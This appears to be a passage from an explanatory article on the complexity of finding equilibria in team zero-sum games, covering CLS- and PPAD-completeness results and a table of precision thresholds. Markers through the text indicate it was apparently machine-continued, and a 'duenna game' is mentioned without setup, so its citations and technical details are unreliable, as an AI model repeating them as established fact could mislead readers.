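Earlier work had already shown that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete for games with many teammates. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) showed that it remains CLS-complete with only two. They start from a game in which two players always get the same payoff, and swapping their actions doesn't change it. Finding an equilibrium of such a game is trivial, since the players can choose the cell with the highest payoff,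 but finding one in which both use the same mixed strategy is CLS-complete. The proof adds an adversary who can bet, for each action, that one player uses it more often than the other. These bets gain nothing if the players use the same strategy, so in any equilibrium they play almost identically. The adversary nearly always takes a safe action instead of betting, and so barely affects the original game.

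The same 2025 work also describes a game between two teammates and an adversary in which the only equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so an algorithm can only approximate it. One teammate plays an action with probability (9√3 − 11)/600, or about 0.008. In the duenna game with unequal losses, the lovers' best equilibrium also involves irrational probabilities, but the game has another equilibrium in which all three players go to the bridge without randomising.

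The problem is harder still against a team of adversaries. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two players face each other. Games between two teams are therefore as hard to solve as games in which every player has different interests, even though they have only two opposing objectives.

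| Players | Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium | Precision at which it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Fast | None |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Errors that shrink exponentially as the game grows |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Errors that shrink only as a power of the game's size |

The last column matters most in practice. Against one adversary, the 2023 algorithm quickly finds equilibria with moderate errors, and the problem is hard only if the answer must be correct to many digits. Between two teams, no fast algorithm can reach even moderate precision unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. The 2026 result also explains why earlier researchers found that natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games. It is not known whether an equilibrium between two small teams is still hard to find when a fixed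 error, such as 0.01, is acceptable.
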